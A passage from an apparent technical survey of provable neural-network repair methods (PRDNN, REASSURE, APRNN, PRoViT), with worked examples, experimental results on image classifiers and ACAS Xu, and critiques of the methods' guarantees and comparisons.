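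They ran the algorithm separately on each of the network's ten convolutional or fully connected layers, with 100, 200, 400 and all 752 photographs. For comparison, they fine-tuned all the weights until the network classified every photograph in the repair set correctly, once with a batch size of 2 and once with 16. They measured drawdown on about 500 ordinary photographs of the same nine classes. The table gives the PRDNN time for the layer with the lowest drawdown.

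| Photographs | Layers repaired | Drawdown, best layer | Drawdown, worst layer | Time, best layer | Drawdown, fine-tuning | Time, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 of 10 | 3.6 points | 39.0 points | 1m39s | 8.2 to 10.2 points | 4m32s to 9m24s |
| 200 | 10 of 10 | 1.1 points | 40.8 points | 2m51s | 9.6 points | 12m20s to 26m35s |
| 400 | 10 of 10 | 5.1 points | 51.4 points | 4m45s | 11.1 to 13.8 points | 34m2s to 1h9m |
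| 752 | 7 of 10 | 5.3 points | 58.8 points | 8m28s | 13.4 to 15.4 points | 1h22m to 2h33m |

Every repair that PRDNN returned had an efficacy of 100%, as the theorem guarantees, and fine-tuning also reached 100%. With all 752 photographs, the solver ran out of time on one layer and proved for two others that no change to the value weights, however large, would make the network classify every photograph correctly.

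Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute the low drawdown to the guarantee that each change is minimal, but their own results make this doubtful. The repair of the worst layer was also minimal for that layer, yet with 752 photographs it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 58.8 points, to about 35%. The choice of layer evidently mattered at least as much as minimality. The reported figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they chose the best layer by its drawdown on the same 500 photographs they used to report the drawdown, where each photograph accounts for 0.2 points.

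The times need a similar adjustment, because finding the best layer means repairing the others too. Repairing the best layer took 8 minutes and 28 seconds, but trying all ten took 1 hour and 26 minutes in parallel and 4 hours and 10 minutes in sequence, longer than either fine-tuning run. Much of the time went into computing Jacobians, which the software of the day could not do efficiently, and all the runs used CPUs rather than GPUs.

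Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried a gentler form of fine-tuning that changed one layer, penalized large changes, and stopped when accuracy on a held-out quarter of the repair set began to fall. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not measurably fall, but it classified at most 28% of the hard ones correctly. They didn't fine-tune a single layer until it reached 100% accuracy on the hard photographs, which would have been the closest comparison with their method.

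### A lookup table as a rival

A lookup table is a much simpler method that also achieves 100% efficacy. Tao and colleagues tested one that stores the correct answer for each input in the repair set and overrides the network whenever one of those inputs appears. It took less than a second to build and had no drawdown. Efficacy and drawdown are the only measures of behavior available for the hard photographs, and on those measures such a table would have outperformed every repair of SqueezeNet.

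The argument for changing weights is that the correction may carry over to new inputs, which a lookup table can never do. Tao and colleagues measured this for PRDNN on digit classifiers that failed on foggy images. They repaired each network on 100 foggy digits and tested it on 9,000 others. Before repair, each network classified fewer than 20% of those 9,000 correctly. In a three-layer network, accuracy rose by 23.3 percentage points on the other foggy digits and fell by 2.1 on clear digits. In a nine-layer network of the same width, the gain was 9.2 points and the loss 9.6. Doubling the width of the nine-layer network gave a gain of 6.6 points and a loss of 3.9. PRDNN clearly beat the lookup table on the shallow network, but it isn't clear that the gain was worth the loss on the deeper ones. Tao and colleagues ran these tests to promote a newer tool from the same research group, though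 they rewrote PRDNN in the same software to make the comparison fair.

### Choosing the layer

The output layer is the natural place to start. No activation function follows it, so its new weights work equally well in an ordinary network, and the second copy is unnecessary. If no repair exists for the output layer, or the repair does too much damage, the next candidates are the layers just before it. On SqueezeNet, repairs to early layers often had very high drawdown, while repairs to late layers consistently had lower drawdown. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore recommend concentrating on the later layers of image classifiers of this kind.

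This is only a rule of thumb. In a repair of a three-layer digit classifier on regions of foggy images, changing the last layer caused more than twice as much drawdown as changing the layer before it. Speed is not a good guide either, because the SqueezeNet layer that was quickest to repair also had the worst drawdown, both with 100 photographs and with 752.

The safest procedure is to run the linear program on several layers and compare the results on held-out ordinary inputs. A second set of ordinary inputs, not used to choose the layer, then gives a fair estimate of the drawdown. If no layer has a repair, a shorter list of inputs may still work. In SqueezeNet, for example, a repair existed in all ten layers for 400 photographs, but not in all of them for 752.

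Some layers may also be too large to repair. Sotoudeh and Thakur left the first layer of a fully connected digit classifier out of their experiments because it has 78,400 weights, connecting 784 pixels to 100 neurons. Memory can become the limit before running time does. For a layer with a million weights in a classifier with a thousand classes, the full Jacobian has a billion entries per image. When Tao and colleagues tried PRDNN on two image classifiers with 60.2 million and 143.7 million parameters, it ran out of memory with only 50 images in the repair set.

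### The price of a second copy

Unless the repair is in the output layer, the repaired network has a different structure from the original. A simple implementation stores two sets of weights and does roughly twice the computation. Tao and colleagues found that the repaired network took 0.35 seconds to process 10,000 digits, compared with 0.2 seconds for the original. The overhead doesn't grow with the number of inputs repaired.

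A careful implementation can reduce this overhead. Only one value layer differs from the original, so the implementation can store just the original network and that layer. The two channels also compute identical numbers up to the repaired layer, so they need to run separately only from there on. Repairing a late layer therefore adds little computation.

The second copy also allows the repaired network's output to jump at the boundary between two linear regions, because the repair changes the functions on either side without moving the boundary. An ordinary ReLU network is continuous, so a tiny change in the input can't cause such a jump. In the worked example, the repaired network's output approaches −1.6 as x rises to 1, and is about −0.47 just above 1. A jump may not matter much in a classifier, whose labels change abruptly anyway, but it could matter in a controller whose output sets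 a steering angle.

Sotoudeh and Thakur suggested future work on converting the decoupled network back into a standard one that still satisfies the specification. The same group later developed methods that keep the original architecture, and *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) then repaired networks that violate properties from the annual competition for network verifiers.

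## Correcting every input in a region

A safety property for a collision-avoidance network covers every position of the other aircraft within some region, and no finite list of inputs can include them all. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore choose a finite set of points where correct outputs guarantee correct outputs everywhere in the region. The linear program from the previous section can then compute the repair.

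### Linear regions and activation patterns

An input's *activation pattern* is the set of ReLUs that are active on it. A *linear region* is a set of inputs that share a pattern. Within a region, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed constants, so it computes a single linear function.

The one-input network from the previous section has three linear regions between −1 and 2, with boundaries at 0 and 1. With two inputs the regions are polygons, and with more they are higher-dimensional polytopes.

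The regions along a straight line are easy to find. The sum entering each first-layer neuron changes at a constant rate along the line, so it crosses zero at most once. Cutting the line at these crossings divides it into pieces on which the first layer is linear. On each piece, the sums entering the second layer also change at a constant rate, so the same step works for every later layer.

### Why the corners are enough

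In a decoupled network, the activation channel alone determines the activation patterns, and a repair changes only the value channel. The repair therefore does not move the linear regions. The repaired network is still linear on each region, though the linear function there may change.

Every point in a polytope is a weighted average of the corners, and a linear function preserves weighted averages. For example, the point a quarter of the way from one corner to another has an output a quarter of the way from the first corner's output to the second's. If the outputs at all the corners satisfy a linear inequality, so does the output at every other point in the polytope. The corners belong to the polytope too, so any correct repair must make their outputs satisfy the inequality.

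A specified region usually spans several linear regions. The algorithm cuts the specified region along their boundaries and collects the corners of every piece, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call *key points*. It attaches the region's requirement to each key point and passes them all to the pointwise algorithm. That algorithm's guarantees then hold for the whole region. The activation functions must be piecewise-linear, because a tanh network has no regions on which it is exactly linear.

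In an ordinary network, changing a hidden layer's weights moves the boundaries, so the old corners may no longer be corners after the repair. Corner-based repair of these networks needs extra constraints to prevent this.

### One region worked in full

Suppose the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The original network's output is −x up to x = 1 and −1 beyond it, so it meets this requirement only up to x = 0.8. The boundary at x = 1 cuts the interval into two pieces, so the key points are 0.5 and 1 for the left piece and 1 and 1.5 for the right piece.

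The repair again changes the first layer, where Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the changes to the weights into h₂ and h₃, and Δ₄ is the change to the bias of h₃.

| Key point | Active neurons | Output after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | h₂ | −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ |
| 1, left piece | h₂ | −1 − Δ₂ |
| 1, right piece | h₂ and h₃ | −1 − Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ |
| 1.5 | h₂ and h₃ | −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ |

All four outputs must lie between −0.8 and −0.4. The first row requires Δ₂ to be between −0.2 and 0.6, and the second requires it to be between −0.6 and −0.2, so Δ₂ must be −0.2. With Δ₃ and Δ₄ at zero, the four outputs are −0.4, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.7. The smallest repair in the l₁ norm is therefore the single change Δ₂ = −0.2.

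The point 1 must appear twice because the output of a decoupled network can jump there, so each side needs its own constraint. In a continuous network, both sides share one value at the boundary, and one constraint would be enough. If the list here contained only the right-hand copy, the solver could return Δ₃ = 0.2 and leave everything else at zero. This change has the same size and satisfies the three remaining constraints, with outputs of −0.5, −0.8 and −0.7. But h₃ is inactive below 1, so the left piece would not change, and the inputs between 0.8 and 1 would still be wrong.

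At x = 1, the sum entering h₃ is exactly zero, so the usual rule would treat the neuron as inactive and produce the left-hand formula for both copies of the point. The algorithm instead takes each copy's activation pattern from the interior of its piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur explain this in an appendix, but their worked example prints the left-hand constraint twice. The mistake doesn't affect the answer in this case.

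### Fog of every density

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, which classified 96.5% of clear digits correctly but only 19.5% of foggy ones. They drew up to 100 lines, each from a clear digit to a foggy copy of it, and required the repaired network to classify every image along each line correctly. The 100 lines produced 16,024 key points, two for each linear region a line crossed, so a line crossed about 80 regions on average. Finding all the regions took one second.

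They repaired either the second layer or the third (output) layer. For comparison, they fine-tuned the whole network on the same number of points, sampled at random from the lines. The table gives drawdown on 10,000 clear digits and generalization on 10,000 foggy ones, both in percentage points. The fine-tuning figures are for the better of two learning rates.

| Lines | Key points | Layer 2: drawdown, generalization | Layer 3: drawdown, generalization | Fine-tuning: drawdown, generalization |
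|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,730 | 1.3, 30.7 | 5.7, 32.1 | 8.3, 27.5 |
| 25 | 4,314 | 1.8, 35.5 | 5.5, 38.3 | 3.8, 51.0 |
| 50 | 8,354 | 2.6, 38.3 | 5.9, 44.5 | 4.7, 55.8 |
| 100 | 16,024 | 2.4, 42.9 | 5.9, 46.0 | 3.2, 60.0 |

With 100 lines, repairing layer 2 took almost 11 minutes and repairing layer 3 took 18 seconds. The linear-programming solver accounted for most of the difference, since it solved for about 10,000 weights in layer 2 and about 1,000 in layer 3.

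With 25 or more lines, fine-tuning generalized better than the better repair by 11 to 14 points, a larger lead than Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest when they write that it sometimes generalized slightly better. It also had lower drawdown than the layer 3 repair in those cases, and with 100 lines it took less than two seconds. But fine-tuning was risky, since with the other learning rate drawdown was between 31 and 56 points in three runs and the fourth never converged. An engineer with a clean validation set could notice a bad run and discard it, so the main reason to use repair here is the proof that, afterward, no density of fog on any of the 100 lines can cause a wrong label. The proof doesn't cover other foggy digits, and the network repaired in layer 2 classified about 62% of those correctly.

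### Ten slices of an aircraft property

The second experiment used an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network with five inputs and five possible advisories. The network violated a property that permits only two of the advisories throughout a five-dimensional input region. Sotoudeh and Thakur randomly selected ten two-dimensional slices of the region, each containing violations, which gave more than 150,000 key points. The repair took 21.2 seconds, including 1.5 seconds to find the linear regions and 7.0 seconds to solve the linear program. It changed only the output layer, so the new weights also work in the ordinary network.

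The test of generalization used 5,466 counterexamples from 12 randomly selected slices, excluding any in the repair set. The repaired network handled 5,176 of these correctly and still failed on 290. It also handled correctly all of another 5,466 sampled points that the original network had gotten right.

Fine-tuning all the weights left only 216 counterexamples uncorrected, but it broke 650 of the correct points and had not finished after 78 minutes. A gentler version that changed one layer and stopped early corrected every counterexample and broke fewer than 1% of the correct points when applied to either of the last two layers. The resulting networks still violated the specification. Depending on the layer, they failed on 10 to 50 of the points sampled from the ten slices, compared with 3 for the original network.

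The repaired network was provably correct on the ten slices, but 290 violations of the property remained outside them. The proof covers almost none of the region because a flat slice has no volume in five dimensions.

### Too many regions, and no way to write "or"

Sotoudeh and Thakur used slices because they couldn't list the linear regions of the whole property. In the worst case, the number of regions is exponential in the size of the network. Theoretical work they cite suggests slower growth in practice, roughly mⁿ for a network with m neurons and an n-dimensional region. For the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network, that formula gives 300 regions on a line, 90,000 in a plane and 2.4 trillion in five dimensions. These are only orders of magnitude, but they are consistent with the limits of the tools at the time, which could handle one dimension for large networks and two for medium-sized ones.

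Repairing a network on many slices of a region does not guarantee that it is correct on the whole region. Tao and colleagues tested this with five misclassified foggy images of the digit 8. For each image, the specification covered every blend of seven rotated copies, a set far too complex to divide into its linear regions. They therefore gave PRDNN 3,187 two-dimensional linear regions sampled from these blends. PRDNN repaired the network on all of them in 64 minutes, but the network still violated the specification on other blends.

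Later methods avoid listing the linear regions. In 2023, Tao and colleagues repaired five-dimensional ACAS Xu properties in full. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (2025) reports repairing all 36 safety-property violations in its tests, compared with 8 for the best earlier method.

The aircraft property posed a second difficulty, because it accepts either of two advisories and a linear program can't express "or". Sotoudeh and Thakur required whichever of the two the faulty network already scored higher. They describe choosing separately at each key point, but the corner argument works only if all corners of a linear region have the same requirement.

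Suppose a network picks the advisory with the highest score, and only the first two of three advisories are allowed. If the scores are (5, 0, 4) at one corner and (0, 5, 4) at another, the network picks an allowed advisory at both. Halfway between them the scores are (2.5, 2.5, 4), so it picks the forbidden one. The proof would therefore have a gap in any linear region whose corners received different advisories. Cutting such a region where the two original scores tie would close the gap but add a few key points.

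### A patch for one linear region

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, by Feisi Fu and Wenchao Li, presents REASSURE, a tool that leaves all the original weights unchanged. It adds a small network whose output is zero except in and around the linear region that contains the faulty input.

REASSURE first writes the linear region A as a list of m inequalities, one for each hidden neuron. It then looks for a linear function p that makes N(x) + p(x) acceptable for every x in A, choosing the one with the smallest maximum size on A. Such a p exists whenever there is an acceptable output y*, because N is linear on A, so p(x) = y* − N(x) is linear too. The claim that the method is complete is based on this.

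The next step is to switch p off outside A. Let zᵢ be the amount by which x satisfies the i-th inequality, with a negative value if x violates it. For a large number γ, define

s(z) = ReLU(γz + 1) − ReLU(γz),

which is 1 when z is at least 0 and 0 when z is at most −1/γ. The *support network* combines these values:

g(x) = ReLU(s(z₁) + … + s(zₘ) − m + 1).

It equals 1 everywhere in A and falls to 0 as soon as x violates any inequality by 1/γ. Finally, with K at least as large as any value of |p(x)|, REASSURE adds

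ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K)

to the network's output. Where g is 1, this equals p(x). Where g is 0, neither ReLU receives a positive number, so the result is zero.

Suppose the one-input network's output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 in the region above 1, where it is currently −1. The smallest patch is the constant p = 0.2, which raises the output to −0.8. With γ = 10, the patch fades out between 1 and 0.9. At 0.95, g is 0.5 and the output is −0.85 instead of −0.95. Below 0.9, the output is unchanged. The repaired network is continuous, unlike a decoupled one, although a larger γ makes the transition steeper.

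Tao and colleagues measured the effect of this locality in the foggy-digit tests described in the previous section. REASSURE corrected all 100 digits in the repair set with zero drawdown and zero generalization, the same scores as the lookup table. It took 8 minutes on a three-layer network and more than four hours on the largest one. The linear regions of a network with 784 input pixels are apparently so small that a patch for one foggy digit almost never covers another. The method is better suited to networks with few inputs, such as the three-input collision-avoidance network on which Fu and Li compared it with PRDNN.

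The patches are also large, because each support network needs an inequality for every hidden neuron. A digit classifier with 89,610 parameters gains 164,851 more for each repaired region. When Tao and colleagues repaired 500 regions of a larger classifier, it grew from 150,210 parameters to 318 million and took a minute to classify one image.

### The dispute over REASSURE's guarantees

Tao and colleagues argue that REASSURE is neither sound nor complete in general, although the title of Fu and Li's paper describes it as both. In their simplest case, two faulty inputs in the same linear region have conflicting requirements, such as two images that need different labels. REASSURE repairs an input by imposing its requirement on the whole region, so it can't satisfy both. According to Tao and colleagues, the tool doesn't detect the conflict and returns an incorrect network instead of reporting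 failure.

They describe two similar problems with polytopes. If a linear region overlaps two polytopes with different requirements, REASSURE adds two patches there, and their sum may be wrong. If two neighboring linear regions have different requirements, the output on their shared boundary may violate both. No network could meet two incompatible requirements at the same point, so a sound tool would have to report that no repair exists.

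All of these cases involve at least two requirements. Fu and Li define a correctness specification as having a single set of acceptable outputs, so the conflicts can't arise under that definition. But their definition of repair for individual inputs allows each input its own correct output, so the objection applies to it. They last revised the paper in July 2022, before Tao and colleagues published the objection, so it contains no reply.

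Whether REASSURE is incomplete depends on which repairs we expect a method to find. Tao and colleagues agree that it can always repair a single input. They call it incomplete because it fails on the three-input example from the previous section, as do PRDNN and, with some settings, their own tool. That example needs a kind of change that REASSURE doesn't consider, so this failure doesn't count against completeness in the narrower sense defined in the first section.

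The soundness objection matters more in practice, because a user could receive a faulty network and believe it correct. Conflicts seem to be rare among separate images, since REASSURE repaired all 100 foggy digits in every network that Tao and colleagues tested. They are more likely when neighboring regions of a controller require different actions. An engineer can find any errors on a list of inputs by running the patched network on each one. To check regions, the engineer could run a verifier on the patched network, since it still consists only of linear layers and ReLUs, but the added neurons make that check harder.

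## Repairing a network without altering its architecture

A repair that keeps the original architecture changes only the network's parameters. Engineers can load the new parameters into the software that already runs the network, and its speed and memory use stay the same. Tao and colleagues point out that an ordinary verifier can also check the repaired network, whereas a decoupled network needs a verifier that can handle its two channels. Their tool, APRNN, preserves the architecture when repairing both lists of inputs and input regions, and it still uses linear programs.

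### Holding every neuron to its state

PRDNN keeps a second copy of the weights so that neurons stay on or off as before. APRNN has only one copy, and adds constraints that forbid any change that would switch a neuron on a repair input. For a list of inputs, it works as follows:

1. Choose a layer k. Its weights may change, and so may the biases of layer k and every later layer.
2. Run the original network on each repair input and record which neurons are active.
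3. Write the sum entering each neuron as an expression in the unknown changes. An active neuron passes its sum on, and an inactive one outputs zero.
4. Require the sum to be at least zero for each active neuron, and below zero for each inactive one.
5. Add the inequalities that the outputs must satisfy.
6. Ask a linear-programming solver for the smallest change that meets all the constraints, or report failure if there is none.

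The expressions are linear because only one layer has free weights and the biases in later layers never multiply another unknown. For each input, the program contains one state constraint per neuron from layer k on, and solving it takes polynomial time.

The method is sound because the constraints in step 4 make the expressions in step 3 exact. If the solver's answer satisfies them, every neuron is in its recorded state, so the outputs constrained in step 5 are the repaired network's actual outputs. Unlike in PRDNN, the boundaries between linear regions can move, as long as none crosses a repair input.

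Tao and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input and three hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(−x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 2), h₃ = ReLU(0.5x), and y = 0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ + h₃ − 0.5.

It outputs 0.25 at −1.5 and −0.25 at −0.5, and the specification requires both outputs to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The repair may change the first layer's weights and all the biases. Only h₁ is active at these inputs. Let w be the weight from x to h₁, b the bias of h₁, and c the output bias. The outputs are then

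0.5(−1.5w + b) + c at −1.5, and 0.5(−0.5w + b) + c at −0.5,

provided that −1.5w + b and −0.5w + b are at least zero and the other two neurons stay off.

The two outputs differ by −0.5w, which is 0.5 at first and must fall to 0.2 or less, so w has to rise from −1 to at least −0.4. With w = −0.4 and b = 0, the outputs are 0.3 + c and 0.1 + c, and c must change from −0.5 to −0.2, which gives repaired outputs of 0.1 and −0.1. Raising b would also work, but b would have to change by 0.6 to have the same effect as changing c by 0.3.

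The new output bias also raises the output by 0.3 at every positive input. To limit such side effects, APRNN minimises the change in the outputs on the repair set as well as the change in the parameters, but neither term covers inputs outside the repair set.

### Repairs that it misses

Keeping the neurons' states fixed makes the problem easy but rules out every repair that would switch a neuron on or off. In the two-input network from the first section, h₁ is off and h₂ is on at the mislabelled point (3, 4). If a repair could change only the hidden weights, keeping those states would leave y₁ = −h₂ and y₂ = h₂, so the network could never choose label 1 at that point. The solver-based method did find a repair of the hidden weights, with a largest change of 0.721, but it switches h₁ on and h₂ off.

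APRNN can make this repair once the biases are also allowed to change. With the same margin of 0.1, it can lower h₂ by adjusting h₂'s weights and bias, and move the two output biases apart, without changing any parameter by more than about 0.228.

The extra biases don't always help. In the three-input example from the section on linear programs, the output must be at most 0.4 for the input 2.5, at least 0.5 for 3, and at most 0.5 for 3.5. These inputs lie in one linear region of the network above, and APRNN's default constraints keep them in one region, so APRNN finds no repair. A user can instead give it a different *reference point* for each input, and it takes the neurons' required states from that point. If the reference point for 2.5 is 1.5, h₂ must be off at 2.5 and on at the other two inputs, and a repair exists. For instance, changing the bias of h₂ from −2 to −2.9 and the weight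 into h₃ from 0.5 to 0.36 gives outputs of 0.4, 0.53 and 0.46.

However, someone has to choose the reference points, and the number of possible combinations of states grows exponentially. Searching these combinations is what slows down exact solvers. APRNN avoids the search by trying only one combination, so its failure doesn't prove that the layer has no repair.

### Correct corners in an incorrect region

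Tao and colleagues describe a region by listing its corners and call it a *V-polytope* (V for vertex). Correct outputs at the corners guarantee correct outputs throughout only if the network is linear on the region.

Suppose the output must also lie between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. If we repair only the corners, one solution has w = −0.4, an output bias of −0.2, and a weight of about 0.366 into h₃. The output is then about 0.35 at x = 1.5 and 0.40 at x = 3, so both corners are correct. But h₂ switches on at x = 2, so the graph bends there. The output rises to about 0.53 at x = 2 before descending, so part of the region violates the specification.

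APRNN prevents this by imposing the same neuron states at all corners of a region. The sum entering a first-layer neuron is linear in x, so if it is non-negative at every corner, it is non-negative throughout the region, and the same holds if it is negative. Each first-layer neuron therefore keeps one state throughout the region, so the inputs to the second layer are also linear in x. The same argument applies to each later layer.

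This argument requires the layers before the one under repair to be linear on the region already. Where they aren't, APRNN first solves one or more linear programs that constrain the neuron states but not the outputs. In the example, this step lowers the weight into h₂ from 1 to 0.75 and the bias of h₂ from −2 to −2.25, so that h₂ switches on at 3 instead of 2. It also lowers the weight into h₃ to about 0.333, which keeps the output at 3 unchanged.

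The final step changes only the output layer. The weight on h₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the weight on h₃ falls from 1 to 0.6, and the bias rises from −0.5 to −0.2. The output now rises linearly from 0.1 at input 1.5 to 0.4 at input 3, so the whole region is correct. Weights in two layers have changed, although each linear program could change the weights of only one layer.

This avoids listing the linear regions, a step that limited PRDNN to lines and two-dimensional slices. But the repaired network must be linear on each specified polytope, even where the original had many linear regions. Splitting a large polytope into smaller ones relaxes this requirement but adds constraints.

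### Digits, photographs and aircraft

The section on linear programs gives PRDNN's results for three classifiers repaired on 100 foggy digits. Tao and colleagues ran APRNN on the same task. Drawdown is measured on clear digits and generalization on 9,000 other foggy digits, both in percentage points.

| Layers × width | APRNN: drawdown, generalization | APRNN: time | PRDNN: drawdown, generalization | PRDNN: time |
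|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 1.3, 31.5 | 5 s | 2.1, 23.3 | 187 s |
| 9 × 100 | 2.7, 19.1 | 92 s | 9.6, 9.2 | 11 s |
| 9 × 200 | 1.4, 24.7 | 372 s | 3.9, 6.6 | 15 s |

APRNN did better on both measures on all three networks, though it was slower on the two deep ones. The tools repaired different layers in two of the three cases, so the table compares choices of layer as well as algorithms. REASSURE, which had not generalized to any other foggy digit, was slower than both tools on every network.

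APRNN also repaired ResNet152 and VGG19, the two large ImageNet classifiers on which PRDNN had run out of memory. It changed a late layer and took 32 to 61 minutes per run. With 50 hard photographs, the drawdown was 1.33 points for ResNet152 and 0.72 for VGG19. With 50 foggy photographs, the drawdown was 1.32 points for ResNet152 and 0.02 for VGG19, and generalization was 19 and 23 points, respectively. The generalization set was the same 50 photographs with thicker or thinner fog, so the generalization figures don't show whether the repair carries over to new scenes.

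The next experiment used the five foggy 8s whose rotated copies span regions too complex for PRDNN. APRNN fully repaired all five regions in 59 seconds. Accuracy on other foggy, rotated 8s rose by 61 points from 36.5%, and accuracy on clear digits rose slightly. However, this generalization set contains only 8s, so a network that had begun to label most foggy digits as 8 would also score well on it, and could still classify clear digits correctly.

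APRNN's advantage is clearest on the ACAS Xu aircraft network, which has only five inputs. Tao and colleagues repaired the network on 24 small five-dimensional boxes of inputs that contained violations of its safety properties. APRNN took 56 seconds and corrected all 169,625 counterexamples they had collected outside the boxes. PRDNN, which had to work with 1,368 sampled points instead of whole boxes, took 848 seconds, corrected 92.6% of the outside counterexamples, and left violations inside the boxes. Both repairs created new violations, at 0.60% of previously safe points for APRNN and 0.45% for PRDNN.

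They then ruled out new violations by repairing the network at once on all the valid inputs to which the five safety properties apply. They divided these inputs into 27,600 simplices, the five-dimensional counterparts of triangles, and APRNN completed the repair in 102 seconds. The resulting network provably satisfies all five properties, a much stronger result than PRDNN's repair of ten flat slices. But the paper gives no drawdown for this repair, and a network can satisfy the properties while giving worse advice than before in the situations they leave open.

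The method doesn't scale to regions with many dimensions, because a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners. A specification that lets 16 pixels of a digit vary independently has 65,536 corners, and APRNN took more than three and a half hours on it. Letting all 784 pixels vary would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

### What a lookup table can match

The lookup table from the section on linear programs can match any pointwise guarantee. Running it alongside the three-layer digit classifier only raised the time to process 10,000 images from 0.2 to 0.26 seconds, so a pointwise guarantee by itself is worth very little.

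Tao and colleagues built an equivalent for regions. For each new input, it solves a linear program to decide whether the input lies in a specified polytope and, if so, overrides the network's answer. On the rotated 8s, it gave the same guarantee as APRNN, with no drawdown and no generalization. Repair is therefore not the only way to get a guarantee over a region either. But the override has to solve linear programs every time the network runs, and the computation grows with the number of corners. The reasons to change the weights instead are that APRNN solves its linear programs only once, before deployment, and that it achieved 61 points of generalization.

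### Freeing only the labels that matter

APRNN relies on activation functions that have linear pieces. Hardswish, for example, is zero below −3 and equal to its input above 3, but curved in between, so APRNN moves every neuron into one of the two linear ranges. Repairing a Hardswish classifier to recognize 100 foggy digits lowered its accuracy on clear digits by 25 percentage points. The drop was 42 points with GELU, the smooth activation function common in transformers.

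A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and its encoder layers relate the patches to one another through operations that are not piecewise linear. The result is a single vector, often of 768 numbers, which a final linear layer turns into one score per label. A linear program can repair this final layer directly, as it can any output layer, but the program is large. With 1,000 labels, the layer has 1,000 × 768 weights and 1,000 biases, or 769,000 unknowns, and each image adds 999 inequalities.

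PRoViT, the tool of Nawas and colleagues, changes only the weights and biases that produce the scores of labels in the repair set. If the images to be repaired have 10 different correct labels, the unknowns number 10 × 768 + 10 = 7,690, a hundredth of the full problem. The scores of the other 990 labels cannot change. For each image, PRoViT therefore requires the correct label's new score to exceed

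- the new scores of the other nine freed labels, and
- the highest score that the original network gave to any label.

The second condition replaces 990 comparisons. It is slightly stricter than necessary, because the highest original score may belong to a freed label. Suppose the original scores are 2 for the correct label, 5 for another freed label and 1 for every other label. Lowering the 5 to 1.5 would correct the answer, but PRoViT requires raising the 2 above 5. The restriction does little harm in practice. Nawas and colleagues found nearly equal drawdown and generalization on repair sets that both the full and the reduced program could handle.

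For 700 corrupted photographs with 14 labels, the reduced program took 261 seconds on the transformer ViT-B/16, compared with 28,115 seconds for the full program. Beyond 700 images, the full program ran out of memory. PRoViT completed a repair for 2,000 images with 40 labels in 1,423 seconds, with a drawdown of 0.12 points and a generalization of 11.7 points. Those images came from 200 photographs, each in ten versions with different amounts of fog or brightness.

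The number of labels affects repair time far more than the number of images. Repairing a larger transformer, ViT-L/32, with 2,000 images and 400 labels took 42 hours, even on a more powerful machine. Fine-tuning the last layer until the network classified every image correctly took 53 seconds and generalized better (11.5 points against 5.4), but its drawdown was 5.7 points instead of 0.12.

Nawas and colleagues therefore offer a combination that fine-tunes the last layer for one round and then uses the linear program to correct the remaining errors. The three variants compare as follows on the transformer DeiT, with 10,000 images covering 20 labels.

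| Method | Drawdown | Generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 0.05 points | 31.5 points |
| Last-layer fine-tuning | 4.33 points | 35.8 points |
| Combination | 0.62 points | 37.5 points |

All three classify the whole repair set correctly. Fine-tuning every layer did far more damage to the network. Fine-tuning on four labels reduced ViT-L/32's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 77.0% to 0.2%. A network that predicts only those four labels can score at most 0.4% on that test, so the fine-tuned network probably stopped predicting the others. A fairer comparison would have included some ordinary photographs of other labels in the fine-tuning data.

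The tests also have the same weakness as the foggy 8s. The generalization set contains only corrupted photographs with the repaired labels, and the drawdown set contains ordinary photographs, so neither would show whether the repaired network now mistakes, say, a foggy mailbox for a traffic light.

### The trouble with ResNet and VGG

Repairing only the last layer generally worked much less well on the two convolutional networks. The linear program lowered ResNet152's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 11.3 points when repairing with 2,000 images of four labels, and by 20.5 points with 20 labels. Fine-tuning the last layer removed almost all of that accuracy. In VGG19, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 38 to 59 points, but the linear program lowered it by only 1.0 to 1.9.

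Nawas and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks reduce an image differently to the numbers that reach the last layer, and leave the theory to future work. One possible factor is the sign of those numbers. In ResNet152, they come from a ReLU followed by averaging, so none is negative. Increasing a label's weights in proportion to one image's vector therefore raises that label's score on every other image or leaves it unchanged. In a vision transformer, the numbers have both signs, so these effects can cancel. But VGG19's last layer also receives no negative numbers, and its linear-program repairs did little damage, so sign can't be the whole explanation.

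Repairs to these networks can also change layers before the last one. In repairs covering only 50 images, APRNN changed a convolutional layer near the end of ResNet152, which lowered accuracy by about 1.3 points.

### Repairing gradients and text classifiers

Tao and Thakur's *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) extends APRNN's idea from a network's outputs to its gradients, which measure how fast the outputs change with the inputs. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the gradient is a product of weight matrices, so it is linear in one layer's weights if the other layers' weights are held constant. In the worked example above, the gradient at −1.5 is 0.5w, so requiring it to lie between −0.2 and 0.2 adds another linear constraint, −0.4 ≤ w ≤ 0.4.

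Tao and Thakur applied such constraints to ResNet classifiers and the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3 to change which parts of an image or sentence appear to drive a prediction, according to gradient-based explanation methods. The guarantee covers only the explanations for a finite list of inputs. A network can have the desired gradients at those inputs without having learned to rely on the right features in general.

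*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents a tool designed to give guarantees for whole sets of inputs by bounding the network's outputs with intervals.

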